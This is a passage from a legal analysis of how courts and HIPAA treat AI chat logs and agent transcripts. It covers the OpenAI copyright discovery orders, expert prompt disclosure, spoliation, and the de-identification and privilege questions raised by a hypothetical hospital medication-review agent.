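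OpenAI began removing identifying details from the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, expecting to search it afterwards and hand over only the matches. In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample. They had earlier estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be responsive to their requests, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. OpenAI answered that parties routinely negotiate search terms, and that the parties in this case had already done so.

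In early November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. On 2 December she declined to reconsider because OpenAI had raised no new facts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

The judges accepted that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. This makes sense if the defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. A company can therefore also widen discovery into its own logs by choosing a particular defence.

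OpenAI's privacy argument relied mainly on two precedents. In *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), a federal appeals court set aside an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls that had not first been limited to the relevant ones. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), a case about a weight-loss app, a magistrate judge told the parties to search users' chats for relevant material and held that the plaintiffs were not entitled to the rest. But *Noom* involved about 2,500 users, and the publishers suing OpenAI had a reason to want the unrelated chats because of their fair-use argument.

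Stein distinguished the wiretap case. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* quotes his view that people have weaker privacy interests in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" than in secretly recorded calls. He also relied on three safeguards: the reduction to 20 million conversations, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order.

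The ruling is somewhat less sweeping than the number of logs makes it seem, because Stein was reviewing a magistrate judge's decision and could overturn it only for clear error or a mistake of law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". His point about voluntary disclosure also applies poorly to agent logs. ChatGPT users choose to send what they type, but the hospital's 40 patients sent nothing to an AI provider and may not know that an agent opened their charts.

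Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. She put off deciding the plaintiffs' request for sanctions.

### The New York Times's own logs

OpenAI and Microsoft had less success when they asked for AI logs from The New York Times. The newspaper's internal tool, ChatExplorer, sent employees' prompts to OpenAI's models through the API. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted all of the tool's prompts and outputs, and a four-hour deposition about how the newspaper had preserved them.

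The court refused both requests on 19 September 2025, holding that the logs were not relevant. Arnold & Porter reports that the court would also have found the request disproportionate, because the newspaper would have had to review tens of thousands of entries for privilege at considerable cost.

By then the newspaper had lost some of the logs. An in-house lawyer had ordered a hold, but the employee responsible for it believed the system already kept the logs for a year, when it actually kept them for 90 days. After discovering the mistake, the newspaper moved the logs to storage with a 360-day limit and sent a second copy to an archive that keeps data for ten years.

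The court held that the accidental loss of the logs did not raise an issue under Rule 37(e) because the logs were irrelevant. If they had mattered to the case, the newspaper would have had to argue that relying on an employee's unchecked belief was a reasonable step to preserve them. An honest mistake of this kind would not show an intent to deprive OpenAI of evidence, but the court could still have ordered measures to cure any prejudice.

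These rulings are consistent with the order to produce 20 million conversations, because ChatGPT's logs record how the product in dispute behaves, whereas ChatExplorer's recorded what one plaintiff's employees did at work. The hospital's transcript resembles ChatGPT's logs, because it records how the hospital investigated the event the patient is suing over.

### Udio's log sample

A music case is following a similar course. On 1 December 2026, Judge Jeannette Vargas ordered Udio, which makes an AI song generator, to give Sony Music a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) quotes the one-sentence order.

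Vargas was granting a joint request for more time, so her order is weak authority for any later dispute over whether a company must produce such logs. It is more useful as an example of procedure. Sony and Udio hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample, which should make it harder for either to claim later that the other skewed it. The order does not specify the sample's size, whether it will include account details, or who may see it.

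### Prompts that an expert's team used

Expert witnesses have to disclose more about their methods than most people involved in a lawsuit. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, an environmental group is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. The group's expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, had to examine a large set of company documents. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter them. Oreskes testified that they used AI "as a sieve" to find documents relevant to a particular question.

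Shell asked for the prompts, and on 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used in producing her report. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that he treated the filtering as part of her method, which an opponent may examine. He also rejected the foundation's argument that the parties' August 2024 email agreement protecting expert notes and drafts covered the prompts. The agreement did not mention AI.

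The foundation said it had not stored any experimental prompts, but Shell had grounds for doubt because Kaurov had mentioned prompts in a sworn declaration. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) reports that Farrish required the foundation to search diligently and, if it found nothing more, to confirm this in a signed response. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* adds that the foundation could face sanctions if that response proved untrue, and that the order covered prompts and queries but not every AI output. The foundation later argued, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, that the order would make it disclose material that did not exist.

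District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. According to Minerva26, he added as a separate ground that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and an expert's report must disclose that basis. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

If a pharmacologist let an agent choose among the 40 charts, the agent might write its own search terms and change them during the search. Those terms would have shaped her opinion even though no person wrote them, so a court could reasonably expect her side to keep them. Saving the agent's complete log, starting with the first search, would be safest.

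Experts' prompts can also be embarrassing. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reported on ChatGPT prompts that revealed how an expert had produced a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The words in the title appear to be a request for a conclusion rather than an analysis, and a jury would probably see them that way.

### How a court might treat a full agent transcript

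In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters*, the court ordered production of a complete ChatGPT exchange that a lawyer had already quoted in part. *Airbnb v. Tillman* did involve an agent, but the remedies Robinson describes concern the agent's access to Airbnb's files, not the agent's own log.

If the patient's lawyer asked for the whole medication review, the hospital could not easily object to its length. At the rate Khan and Kumar K S found in coding sessions, the run would produce a few dozen records. A lawyer could review that many in a day or so, although 40 charts would add a good deal of reading. The burden argument that helped The New York Times would be much stronger if the patient asked for every review the agent did that year.

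The other patients' privacy is a better objection. A judge would probably order the hospital to produce the instruction, the tool calls, the approvals and everything about the patient who is suing, but to remove or disguise information about the other 39 patients. If the suing patient's lawyer argued that the agent had missed a fourth wrong dose, the judge might also allow access to some of the other patients' charts under strict terms. The reasoning trace would be relevant, so the hospital would need a privilege to withhold it.

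### Subpoenas and warrants to providers

A lawyer who cannot get a log from the hospital may subpoena the AI provider, even if the provider is not part of the lawsuit. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages in response to a civil subpoena without consent. Congress wrote the Act for early email and data storage, and how it applies to AI providers is open to argument. Judges usually prefer that the lawyer ask the hospital, which can retrieve the provider's copy itself.

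Prosecutors have more power to demand records from a provider. They normally need a search warrant for the contents of stored communications, but they can get basic account records with a subpoena. A court can also forbid the provider from telling its customer about the demand, at least for a time, so the hospital might not know that investigators have its transcript.

### Ways to limit what the other side sees

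A sample of logs is useful when the dispute is about how often something happens. It worked for the publishers because they wanted to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. A sample would be of little use to a patient who wants to know what an agent did with one chart, but that patient might need a sample of other runs to show that the agent regularly overlooked wrong doses. Arnold & Porter suggests that parties agree to look at metadata or a sample before any broad review of content.

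De-identification removes names and other identifying details, which reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't make people untraceable. OpenAI reminded the court that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users under anonymous labels, and reporters at The New York Times identified one of them. Tests by Xu and colleagues showed that agent logs carry a similar risk. The patient's lawyer may also need to know that two entries concern the same person, so the hospital should replace each name with a consistent code instead of deleting it.

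A protective order can restrict the most sensitive material to attorneys' eyes only. The other side's outside lawyers, and usually its approved experts, may then read it, but its managers and staff may not. If the drug's supplier joined the lawsuit, it might demand this restriction for its manufacturing records, and the hospital might want it for parts of the log that reveal how its security works. The drawback is that the lawyers who receive the material can't show it to their own client and ask what it means.

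A party that withholds material as privileged must provide a privilege log, which describes each item in enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim but doesn't reveal the protected content. An agent can make this log very long. If it revised the memo to the hospital's lawyer a dozen times, the transcript could contain a dozen drafts, along with repeated copies in the message list. Since December 2025, the federal rules have required parties to discuss early in the case how and when they will provide privilege logs. The hospital could then propose a single entry for all the drafts of the memo.

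Even a careful review will miss something in a large log. Suppose the hospital accidentally hands over the fourth draft of the memo. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the hospital keeps its privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and it took reasonable steps to prevent the error and to correct it promptly. The patient's lawyer can dispute each point.

A Rule 502(d) order avoids most of that argument. A federal judge can order in advance that disclosures connected with the lawsuit do not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. If the order is well drafted, the hospital can demand the memo back without proving how careful it was. The order also binds other federal and state courts, so the supplier could not argue in a later case that the disclosure waived the privilege. A private agreement would bind only the parties to it.

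Anyone producing agent logs in federal court should ask for such an order at the outset, because it takes little effort to get and the risk of disclosing protected material is high. However, the order cannot make the opposing lawyer forget what the memo contained, and it does not turn an ordinary business record into a privileged one. It covers only privilege and work product, so it offers no remedy if the hospital discloses patients' records by mistake. It also does not restore a privilege that the hospital lost before the lawsuit, for example when an agent copied legal advice into an email to the supplier.

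### When routine deletion becomes spoliation

A company may delete agent logs on a regular schedule if no law, contract or court order requires it to keep them and it does not reasonably anticipate a lawsuit to which they are relevant. K&L Gates points out that a company may not need to keep exploratory prompts and drafts that did not inform a business decision. A written schedule, applied consistently, is good evidence that the company did not single out records to destroy.

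Suppose the hospital deletes transcripts after 30 days. If nobody had reported a problem with the drug, the hospital could ordinarily let the logs of that month's routine reviews expire, subject to the record-keeping laws that apply to it. Once the nurse reports a possible wrong dose, it is less clear whether the hospital can still do so, because hospitals receive many such reports and most do not lead to a lawsuit. But when the agent finds three wrong doses and the officer writes to the hospital's lawyer about them, the hospital would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a claim. It should suspend deletion of that transcript the same day.

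If the hospital later claims that the memo is work product because it expected litigation when the agent wrote it, the patient's lawyer will reply that the duty to preserve had begun by then. The hospital would find that hard to dispute, because both the protection and the duty depend on when it expected a lawsuit.

The duty does not require the hospital to keep a record of everything its agents do. Arnold & Porter recommends a targeted hold, limited to the people, tools and subjects involved in the dispute. For the medication review, the hold would cover the transcript, the two emails, the memo, the matching entries in the chart system and any copies that contain something the main copy lacks. The hospital can move these to a separate store that few people can open and let its other logs expire on schedule. Maatman and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the OpenAI orders, advising companies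 to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products.

A company's obligations are less clear if its system never stored the relevant records. The duty to preserve generally covers existing evidence and does not require anyone to create more. But K&L Gates advises companies to turn on logging where necessary when they expect a lawsuit, and courts have been unsympathetic to parties that let messages disappear during one. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed in its duty by letting employees decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. A court could respond similarly to a hospital that received the patient's complaint and then used an agent to investigate the claim with all logging switched off.

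## HIPAA and other protections for health information in agent logs

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep a log, so they can't avoid these disputes by keeping none. In ordinary software, this requirement rarely conflicts with HIPAA's limits on the use of patient data, because the logs contain little more than user names, times and record numbers. Complying with both is harder when the log is an agent's full transcript.

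### What HIPAA requires a hospital to record

The duty to keep a log comes from the Security Rule, the part of the HIPAA regulations that deals with electronic PHI. Its audit-controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use electronic PHI (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). The hospital's agent uses electronic PHI and the server holding its transcripts contains it, so the standard applies to both.

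HIPAA Journal reports that the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has confirmed that keeping and reviewing audit logs is mandatory, but the standard doesn't specify what data to record. Each organisation must decide what is reasonable based on its own risk analysis and technical set-up, according to a federal document hosted by the security company Ordr.

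HIPAA therefore doesn't require a full transcript. An entry showing that the agent opened a particular chart at 10:42 on the officer's authority would probably satisfy the standard, and adding the chart's text would not improve compliance.

Two neighbouring provisions suit agents well, although HHS wrote them in 2003. A hospital may give access only to people "or software programs" that have access rights, and it must assign each user a unique name or number for tracking. If several agents and their supervisors shared one account, the hospital would struggle to show that it could track any of them.

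Certified chart systems have had to meet a stricter standard. ONC, the HHS office that sets certification rules for health software, describes the criterion in *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025). The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete its audit log, and it must detect any alteration. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed this criterion for removal, and its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule issued in October, removes or revises a range of criteria to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital buying a chart system now should ask for tamper-resistant logs in the contract. Certification is voluntary for developers, and the hospital's duty under the Security Rule doesn't depend on it.

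### How long HIPAA logs have to last

The HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years from the date they were created or last in effect, whichever is later. This applies to written policies and procedures and to records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires an organisation to document. It does not apply to logs in general, although people often say that HIPAA logs must be kept for six years. The Privacy Rule, which governs uses and disclosures of PHI, has a similar provision that covers, for example, a hospital's list of the records that patients may see, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

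It is unclear whether this includes every raw log entry. The hospital must have a mechanism that records activity, but the rule doesn't describe each line of its output as required documentation. A signed report that someone reviewed March's logs and investigated two odd entries fits the wording much better. Many hospitals keep raw access logs for six years as a precaution, which is sensible when an entry is a line of metadata. But precaution is a poor reason to keep the text of 40 charts that long, since the originals are still in the chart system.

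HHS proposed stricter security rules in January 2025 that would set a more detailed standard for audit trails and require encryption with few exceptions. A hospital may currently decide against encryption if it documents why encrypting would not be reasonable. The proposal is still not law. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the work as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to adopt at least some of the proposal.

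In November, the EHR Association, which represents electronic health record developers, objected in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal ties encryption and passwords to authoritative sources without naming any. A hospital designing an agent log today has to follow the 2003 wording, though encrypting the log would be wise under either version.

### The minimum-necessary rule

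According to Groom Law Group's *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist* (2024), an organisation covered by HIPAA needs a patient's written authorisation to use or disclose protected health information (PHI), except for treatment, payment, health care operations or another purpose the rules list. Health care operations include quality reviews, audits and legal work.

Even for a permitted purpose, the organisation must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum necessary PHI. The main exception covers disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, for treatment. Without this exception, a doctor might have to justify asking for each page of a chart and could miss an allergy. The rule also doesn't apply when the patient receives the information or authorises the disclosure, when another law requires the disclosure, or when HHS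 investigates compliance.

The exception depends on the purpose, so it could cover some of an agent's work and not the rest. If a doctor asked the agent to get a patient's history from another hospital before prescribing, the request would be exempt. The medication review searches for past errors across many patients, which makes it a quality review, so the minimum-necessary rule applies.

Under the rule, an organisation may not use or request an entire medical record unless it can justify needing all of it. The hospital has a fair argument for using the whole chart, because evidence of a wrong dose may appear in a nursing note, and the right dose can depend on a patient's weight or kidney function. But it could have given the agent a tool that returned those items first and opened the rest of the chart only when something looked wrong. That would also have kept most of the unrelated diagnoses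 out of the transcript.

HHS based its November 2026 revision of the Privacy Rule on a proposal that included another exception. NCVHS (2026), a federal advisory committee, described it as covering disclosures to health plans that coordinate an individual patient's care. Such an exception would not help a hospital looking for dosing errors.

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule limits how health information is used, disclosed and requested, but it doesn't set a deletion date. If the agent had good reason to read a chart, storing the text afterwards is not clearly a violation in itself. However, every employee who opens the log uses the text again, and sending it to a monitoring vendor is a disclosure, so each needs its own justification. A hospital that keeps full transcripts will have to justify many more uses and disclosures than one that logs only chart numbers.

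### AI providers and consumer chatbots

HIPAA covers contractors that create, receive, maintain or transmit PHI on behalf of a hospital, insurer or other covered organisation, and calls them business associates. When a hospital's agent sends charts to a model, the company running the model is normally a business associate.

The hospital and the provider must sign a contract that limits how the provider may use the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the protected health information if feasible. OpenAI and Anthropic sign such contracts for some business services but not for consumer accounts. Without a contract, the hospital violates HIPAA by sending the charts, even if no one at the provider reads them.

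A model provider needs a business associate agreement even under zero data retention, because it still receives and processes the text. A vendor that stores the agent's logs also needs one. According to HHS, so does a cloud company that holds only encrypted records and has no key.

Hall Render's *Health Care Privacy Law Takeaways for a Compliant 2026* (2026) advises hospitals to find out whether an AI vendor will train on their data and whether it will de-identify any of it. A business associate may use PHI only as its contract and HIPAA allow, and training a general model for other customers would be hard to justify as work for the hospital. But HIPAA doesn't restrict properly de-identified data, so a clause that lets the vendor de-identify charts can also let it train on the result.

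A patient who tells a consumer chatbot about a wrong dose, or even uploads an entire medical chart, usually has no HIPAA protection, because the chatbot's provider isn't working for a hospital or insurer. Other laws may still help. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its breach-notification rule covers some health apps. Washington and a few other states have their own consumer health-data laws.

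This situation will probably become more common. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the November rule lets patients have their electronic records sent free of charge to a "personal health application", a consumer app that no HIPAA-covered organisation or business associate manages. A general chatbot may not meet that definition, but moving records to one has a similar effect, since HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not the app's. If a nurse instead pasted the chart into a personal chatbot account, the disclosure would almost certainly be unlawful, and the hospital would be responsible for it.

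### Which parts of the hospital's transcript are PHI

PHI has to concern someone's health, care or payment for care, and it must identify that person or give a reasonable basis for identifying them. Applied to the medication review, the test gives these results:

| Part of the transcript | PHI? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing rules and tool list: no. Stored notes about earlier patients: yes |
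| Instruction | Yes, because it names the patient and describes the suspected error |
| Reasoning trace | Yes, wherever it discusses an identifiable patient. A guess that a nurse was careless is not health information about the nurse |
| Tool calls | Chart numbers in a review of one drug: yes. The supplier's address: no |
| Returned data | Yes |
| Approvals and retries | The rejected email with the patient's name: yes. The time of the approval: not by itself |
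| Output | The memo and summary, if they identify the three patients: yes. The email as sent: probably not |

Separating these parts after a run takes effort, so most hospitals would do better to treat the whole transcript as PHI.

The officer was right to reject the first email because it disclosed more PHI than the supplier needed. HIPAA lets a hospital give PHI to a company responsible for a drug regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, for purposes such as reporting a safety problem. But the minimum-necessary rule still applies, and the supplier could answer a question about a batch label without knowing who took the drug.

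HIPAA lets the patient-safety officer, the compliance staff, the hospital's lawyers and the security team read the transcript for oversight, because their work counts as health care operations. An outside law firm and the vendor of an AI monitor that reads the log each need a business-associate contract first. The hospital must still decide what information each group of staff needs. The patient-safety officer needs the doses, whereas a security analyst looking into a suspicious login may need only times, accounts and destinations. The hospital would have difficulty defending a single access role that let all of these staff read every transcript.

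### If someone breaks into the log store

HIPAA treats any unauthorised access to unsecured PHI as a breach unless the hospital documents an assessment showing a low probability that the data was compromised. The assessment must cover what the data was and how easily it identifies people, who received it, whether that person actually viewed or acquired it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

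If the presumption stands, the hospital must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must tell HHS at the same time, and if more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also tell the news media there. The hospital reports smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If the breach happens at a business associate, that company must notify the hospital, which remains responsible for telling the patients unless the contract assigns that task to the business associate.

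The hospital would write to 40 patients if the intruder took only the medication review, but it might have to write to tens of thousands if the log store held a year of full transcripts.

These notification duties don't apply to the theft of a file encrypted in line with HHS's guidance, as long as the thief doesn't have the key. Encryption doesn't help when an intruder logs in with a stolen password and the system decrypts the records for them.

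The hospital also needs logs to find out whom it must notify. According to HIPAA Journal, audit trails can establish whether someone accessed PHI and which patients were affected. A record of which transcripts the intruder opened, and which chart numbers each contained, would be enough.

### Whether patients can demand the log

Any of the 40 patients may ask for their records. HHS's *What personal health information do individuals have a right under HIPAA* explains that the right covers PHI in a "designated record set". The set consists of medical and billing records and, in the definition Bricker Graydon quotes, any other records an organisation uses "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals.

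Lawyers for hospitals generally conclude that patients can't use this right to get ordinary access logs. Hall Render reasons that these logs are produced by a security safeguard, contain no medical information and aren't used for treatment, billing or decisions about the patient. Mulholland (2026), a lawyer at the firm HortySpringer, reaches the same conclusion but adds that a patient who sues could get the logs through discovery.

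The reasoning is less convincing for a full agent transcript, which contains medical information and may well influence a decision. Holland & Hart's *HIPAA Patient Access and Designated Record Sets* notes that the test is whether the hospital used the record itself, not just the PHI in it, to make decisions about individuals. HHS guidance quoted by the firm gives peer-review files and quality-control records as examples that may fall outside the designated record set. The medication review resembles those. But if a doctor relied on the agent's findings to change one patient's treatment, that patient would have a good argument for seeing at least the findings. The argument for treating a transcript as part of the record would be even stronger if the agent recommended doses on the ward.

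Patients also have no right under HIPAA to access information that an organisation compiles in reasonable anticipation of a lawsuit. They can still get the underlying medical records, according to Holland & Hart's *Guide to Patient Access*.

The November rule cuts the time to answer such requests from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days, Pennic reports. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and hospitals have a further 180 days to comply. A hospital that mixed 40 patients' data in one transcript would have to remove the other 39 patients' data before giving anyone a copy, which is hard to do carefully in 15 days.

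Patients can separately request an accounting of certain disclosures of their PHI. It leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, so it would not normally mention the agent or its provider. In 2009 Congress called for a fuller accounting of disclosures made through electronic records, but according to Hall Render, HHS had still not issued the regulations needed to implement it as of March 2026.

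Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations Accounting of Disclosures of Protected Health Information* reports that when HHS wrote the Privacy Rule, some commenters wanted patients to have the full audit trail of who opened their charts, arguing that insiders commit most abuses, while others warned of an enormous volume of records. The concern about volume is weaker now that software can pick out one patient's entries. A hospital could reasonably tell patients which agents opened their charts, when and why, without giving them the transcripts, and HIPAA does not prohibit hospitals from doing this voluntarily.

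### Two routes to de-identification

HIPAA stops applying to health information once an organisation has de-identified it, and the regulations offer two ways to do so.

**Safe Harbor** requires removing 18 types of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These identifiers include names, most locations smaller than a state, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and all parts of dates directly related to the person except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

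Expert Determination requires a person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge to conclude that the risk of identification is very small. The expert must consider who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get, and document the analysis.

Safe Harbor is easier to apply but removes details that investigators need. Without the month, day and hour of each dose, nobody could tell from the hospital's log whether the patient received two doses too close together. An expert could approve a log that kept the time between doses but dropped the calendar dates.

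A third option is a limited data set, which omits names, record numbers and most other direct identifiers but may keep dates and towns. The hospital could share it for operations, research or public health under an agreement that bars the recipient from identifying patients. It is still PHI, but it would suit an engineer studying whether agents open more of each chart than they use.

#### Why a digest of the record number is not enough

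HIPAA lets an organisation put a code on de-identified records so that it can re-identify them later. The code must not be derived from information about the person, and nobody else should be able to work out the person's identity from it. The organisation may not use or disclose the code for any other purpose, or reveal how to reverse it.

Engineers often replace a record number with its digest, a short fixed-length code computed from the number. This fails the rule because the digest derives from the patient's identifier. It is also weak protection, because if a hospital's record numbers have seven digits, anyone with a laptop can compute the digests of all ten million possible numbers in under a minute and use them to identify the record numbers in the log.

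HHS guidance from 2012 treated a digest computed without a secret key as an identifying element. An expert might approve a digest that depends on a well-protected secret, but Safe Harbor's code rule would still exclude it. The simplest compliant method is to give each patient a random code and keep the table linking codes to patients in a separate, restricted system.

### How much automated redaction misses

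Most health information in a transcript is free text, so a hospital needs software to find the identifiers and can't de-identify the transcript just by deleting a few columns. How well the software finds them varies a great deal with the text.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one standard collection of clinical notes and found only 39% of the names in another collection, of nursing notes. Older dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital therefore has to test the software on its own notes rather than rely on a vendor's headline figure. Agent logs would need a separate test because they also contain identifiers in search terms and file names.

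*Morpheus* (2026) reports a better result for a system that removes identifiers from Greek clinical text. The system caught 7,666 of 7,937 identifiers, or 96.6%. Of the 271 it missed, 199 concerned an institution's identity. Only three were complete values linked to a patient, and none was the patient's own complete identifier. The test measured only the automatic stage. A separate scan flagged both telephone numbers the system missed, and in real use a person reviews flagged documents.

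Software that removes a high percentage of identifiers can still leave many in a large log. If the 40 charts contained 2,000 identifiers, missing 3.4% of them would leave about 68. Safe Harbor has no permitted error rate, so a file with one missed name doesn't qualify. An expert can consider the error rate, the kind of information the software tends to miss, and who will see the result.

Published rates may also be too favourable. Researchers normally score redaction software against notes in which people have marked the identifiers. If those people missed an identifier, the software's failure to find it doesn't count as an error. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) found identifiers that both the software and the marked notes had missed.

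Removing every listed identifier may not hide the patient's identity. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that sensitive facts can still be recovered from a person's job, location, family relationships and medical history over time. It adds that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups.

Redaction can also damage the evidence. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models used for redaction, points out that mistakes may change clinically relevant facts. If the software mistook a drug's brand name for a surname and replaced it, the redacted medication review could mislead anyone who relied on it.

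Keeping chart text out of a log is easier than reliably removing it afterwards. The most capable AI models might do better at redaction, but many run only on a provider's servers, so a hospital would have to send out the unredacted log to use them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* notes that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid this for clinical notes.

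### Courts can order disclosure

HIPAA sets confidentiality rules, not an evidentiary privilege, and it doesn't let a hospital refuse a valid court order. Under 45 CFR 164.512(e), a hospital may disclose PHI in a lawsuit if a court or tribunal orders it, but only the information the order expressly authorises. An order to produce the suing patient's part of the medication review would not permit the hospital to send the other 39 charts.

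Before disclosing PHI in response to a lawyer's subpoena or discovery request without a court order, the hospital needs satisfactory assurance that the requesting party has made reasonable efforts either to notify the patients or to get a qualified protective order. Such an order bars the parties from using the PHI outside the lawsuit and requires them to return or destroy it when the lawsuit ends. In criminal investigations, a grand jury subpoena can be enough without this assurance, under a different provision.

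When the hospital is a defendant, it may use PHI for its defence because legal work is part of health care operations, but the minimum-necessary rule still applies.

A judge can still refuse a request on privacy grounds. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), the federal government wanted the records of 45 abortion patients to defend a statute. A federal appeals court held that HIPAA had not created a privilege for the records, but it blocked the subpoena anyway because the harm to the patients outweighed the records' likely value as evidence. The court did not think the plan to remove names was enough, since people who knew a patient might still recognise her. The 37 patients who received correct doses could make a similar argument, although the hospital's search of their charts is more central to its case.

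State law may add protection. Many states have a doctor-patient privilege, but federal courts don't recognise one in cases under federal law. Patients who sue over an injury also usually give up the privilege for the condition in dispute.

### Protections that resist discovery

Since *Jaffee v. Redmond*, federal courts have recognized a psychotherapist privilege that protects confidential communications between patients and licensed psychotherapists, including clinical social workers. Unlike HIPAA, this privilege can block a demand for evidence. It belongs to the patient, so a hospital can't waive it by copying a therapist's account of a session into an agent's log. Judges disagree about how readily patients lose the privilege by claiming damages for emotional harm.

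HIPAA also has special rules for psychotherapy notes, a therapist's own notes about the content of counselling sessions. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) explains that HIPAA generally treats all PHI alike, but disclosing these notes requires heightened written authorisation, and hospitals store them separately from the record that patients can see. The notes meet the definition only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the chart. An agent that copied them into a general transcript would undermine that separation. The definition excludes prescriptions, so the hospital could block the agent from the notes without hiding any medication doses.

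The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 may offer the hospital its best protection for the agent's reasoning. It lets a hospital report errors and analyses to a patient safety organisation, an expert body listed by HHS, without creating evidence for lawsuits. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes material the hospital develops for such a report and then submits, as well as deliberations and analysis within its system for handling these reports. The protection applies in federal and state courts, with narrow exceptions, including one for some criminal cases.

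If the hospital had run the medication review inside that system, the agent's search for errors and its guesses about their cause would look much like protected analysis, though no court appears to have decided whether a model's reasoning trace qualifies. This protection would suit a safety review better than attorney-client privilege or work product because it would not depend on a lawyer's involvement or an expected lawsuit.

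The Act doesn't protect patients' charts, billing records or other original records, or information that exists separately from the reporting system. In 2016 guidance, HHS added that records a hospital must keep under other laws aren't protected either. The Security Rule requires some log of who opened the 40 charts, so the hospital probably couldn't shield those entries. If the software also sent a full transcript to a general monitoring store, the patient's lawyer would argue that this copy existed separately and had never been protected.

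Courts have disagreed about material with more than one purpose. Florida's supreme court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) that the Act did not protect incident reports required by state law. In *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Act can protect material even if the hospital did not create it solely for a patient safety organisation. A hospital that uses one agent run for safety analysis, compliance and staff discipline therefore risks losing the Act's protection.

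The protection can also make accountability harder, because the Act makes the material confidential and the hospital can't freely show its analysis to the supplier or use it publicly to defend itself. A hospital that might need to prove what its agent did should keep the plain record of actions outside the protected system and put only the analysis inside. Many states also protect peer review, in which clinicians assess each other's work, but federal courts often don't apply these state rules in cases under federal law.

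**Substance-use records.** Records from many addiction-treatment programmes have additional protection under a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2. Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* notes that other providers often receive these records while treating a patient, so one of the 40 charts could easily contain some.

A 2024 rule made the records easier to share for care. According to ICD10monitor's *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*, a patient can now give a single consent for treatment, payment and operations, and a hospital that receives the records may generally pass them on under HIPAA's rules.

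The limits on using the records in legal proceedings remain much stricter. Without the patient's consent or a special court order, nobody may use them against the patient in a civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding. An ordinary subpoena is not enough. To issue the order for most civil purposes, a judge must find that other ways of getting the information are unavailable or would not work, and that the public interest outweighs the harm to the patient and to treatment.

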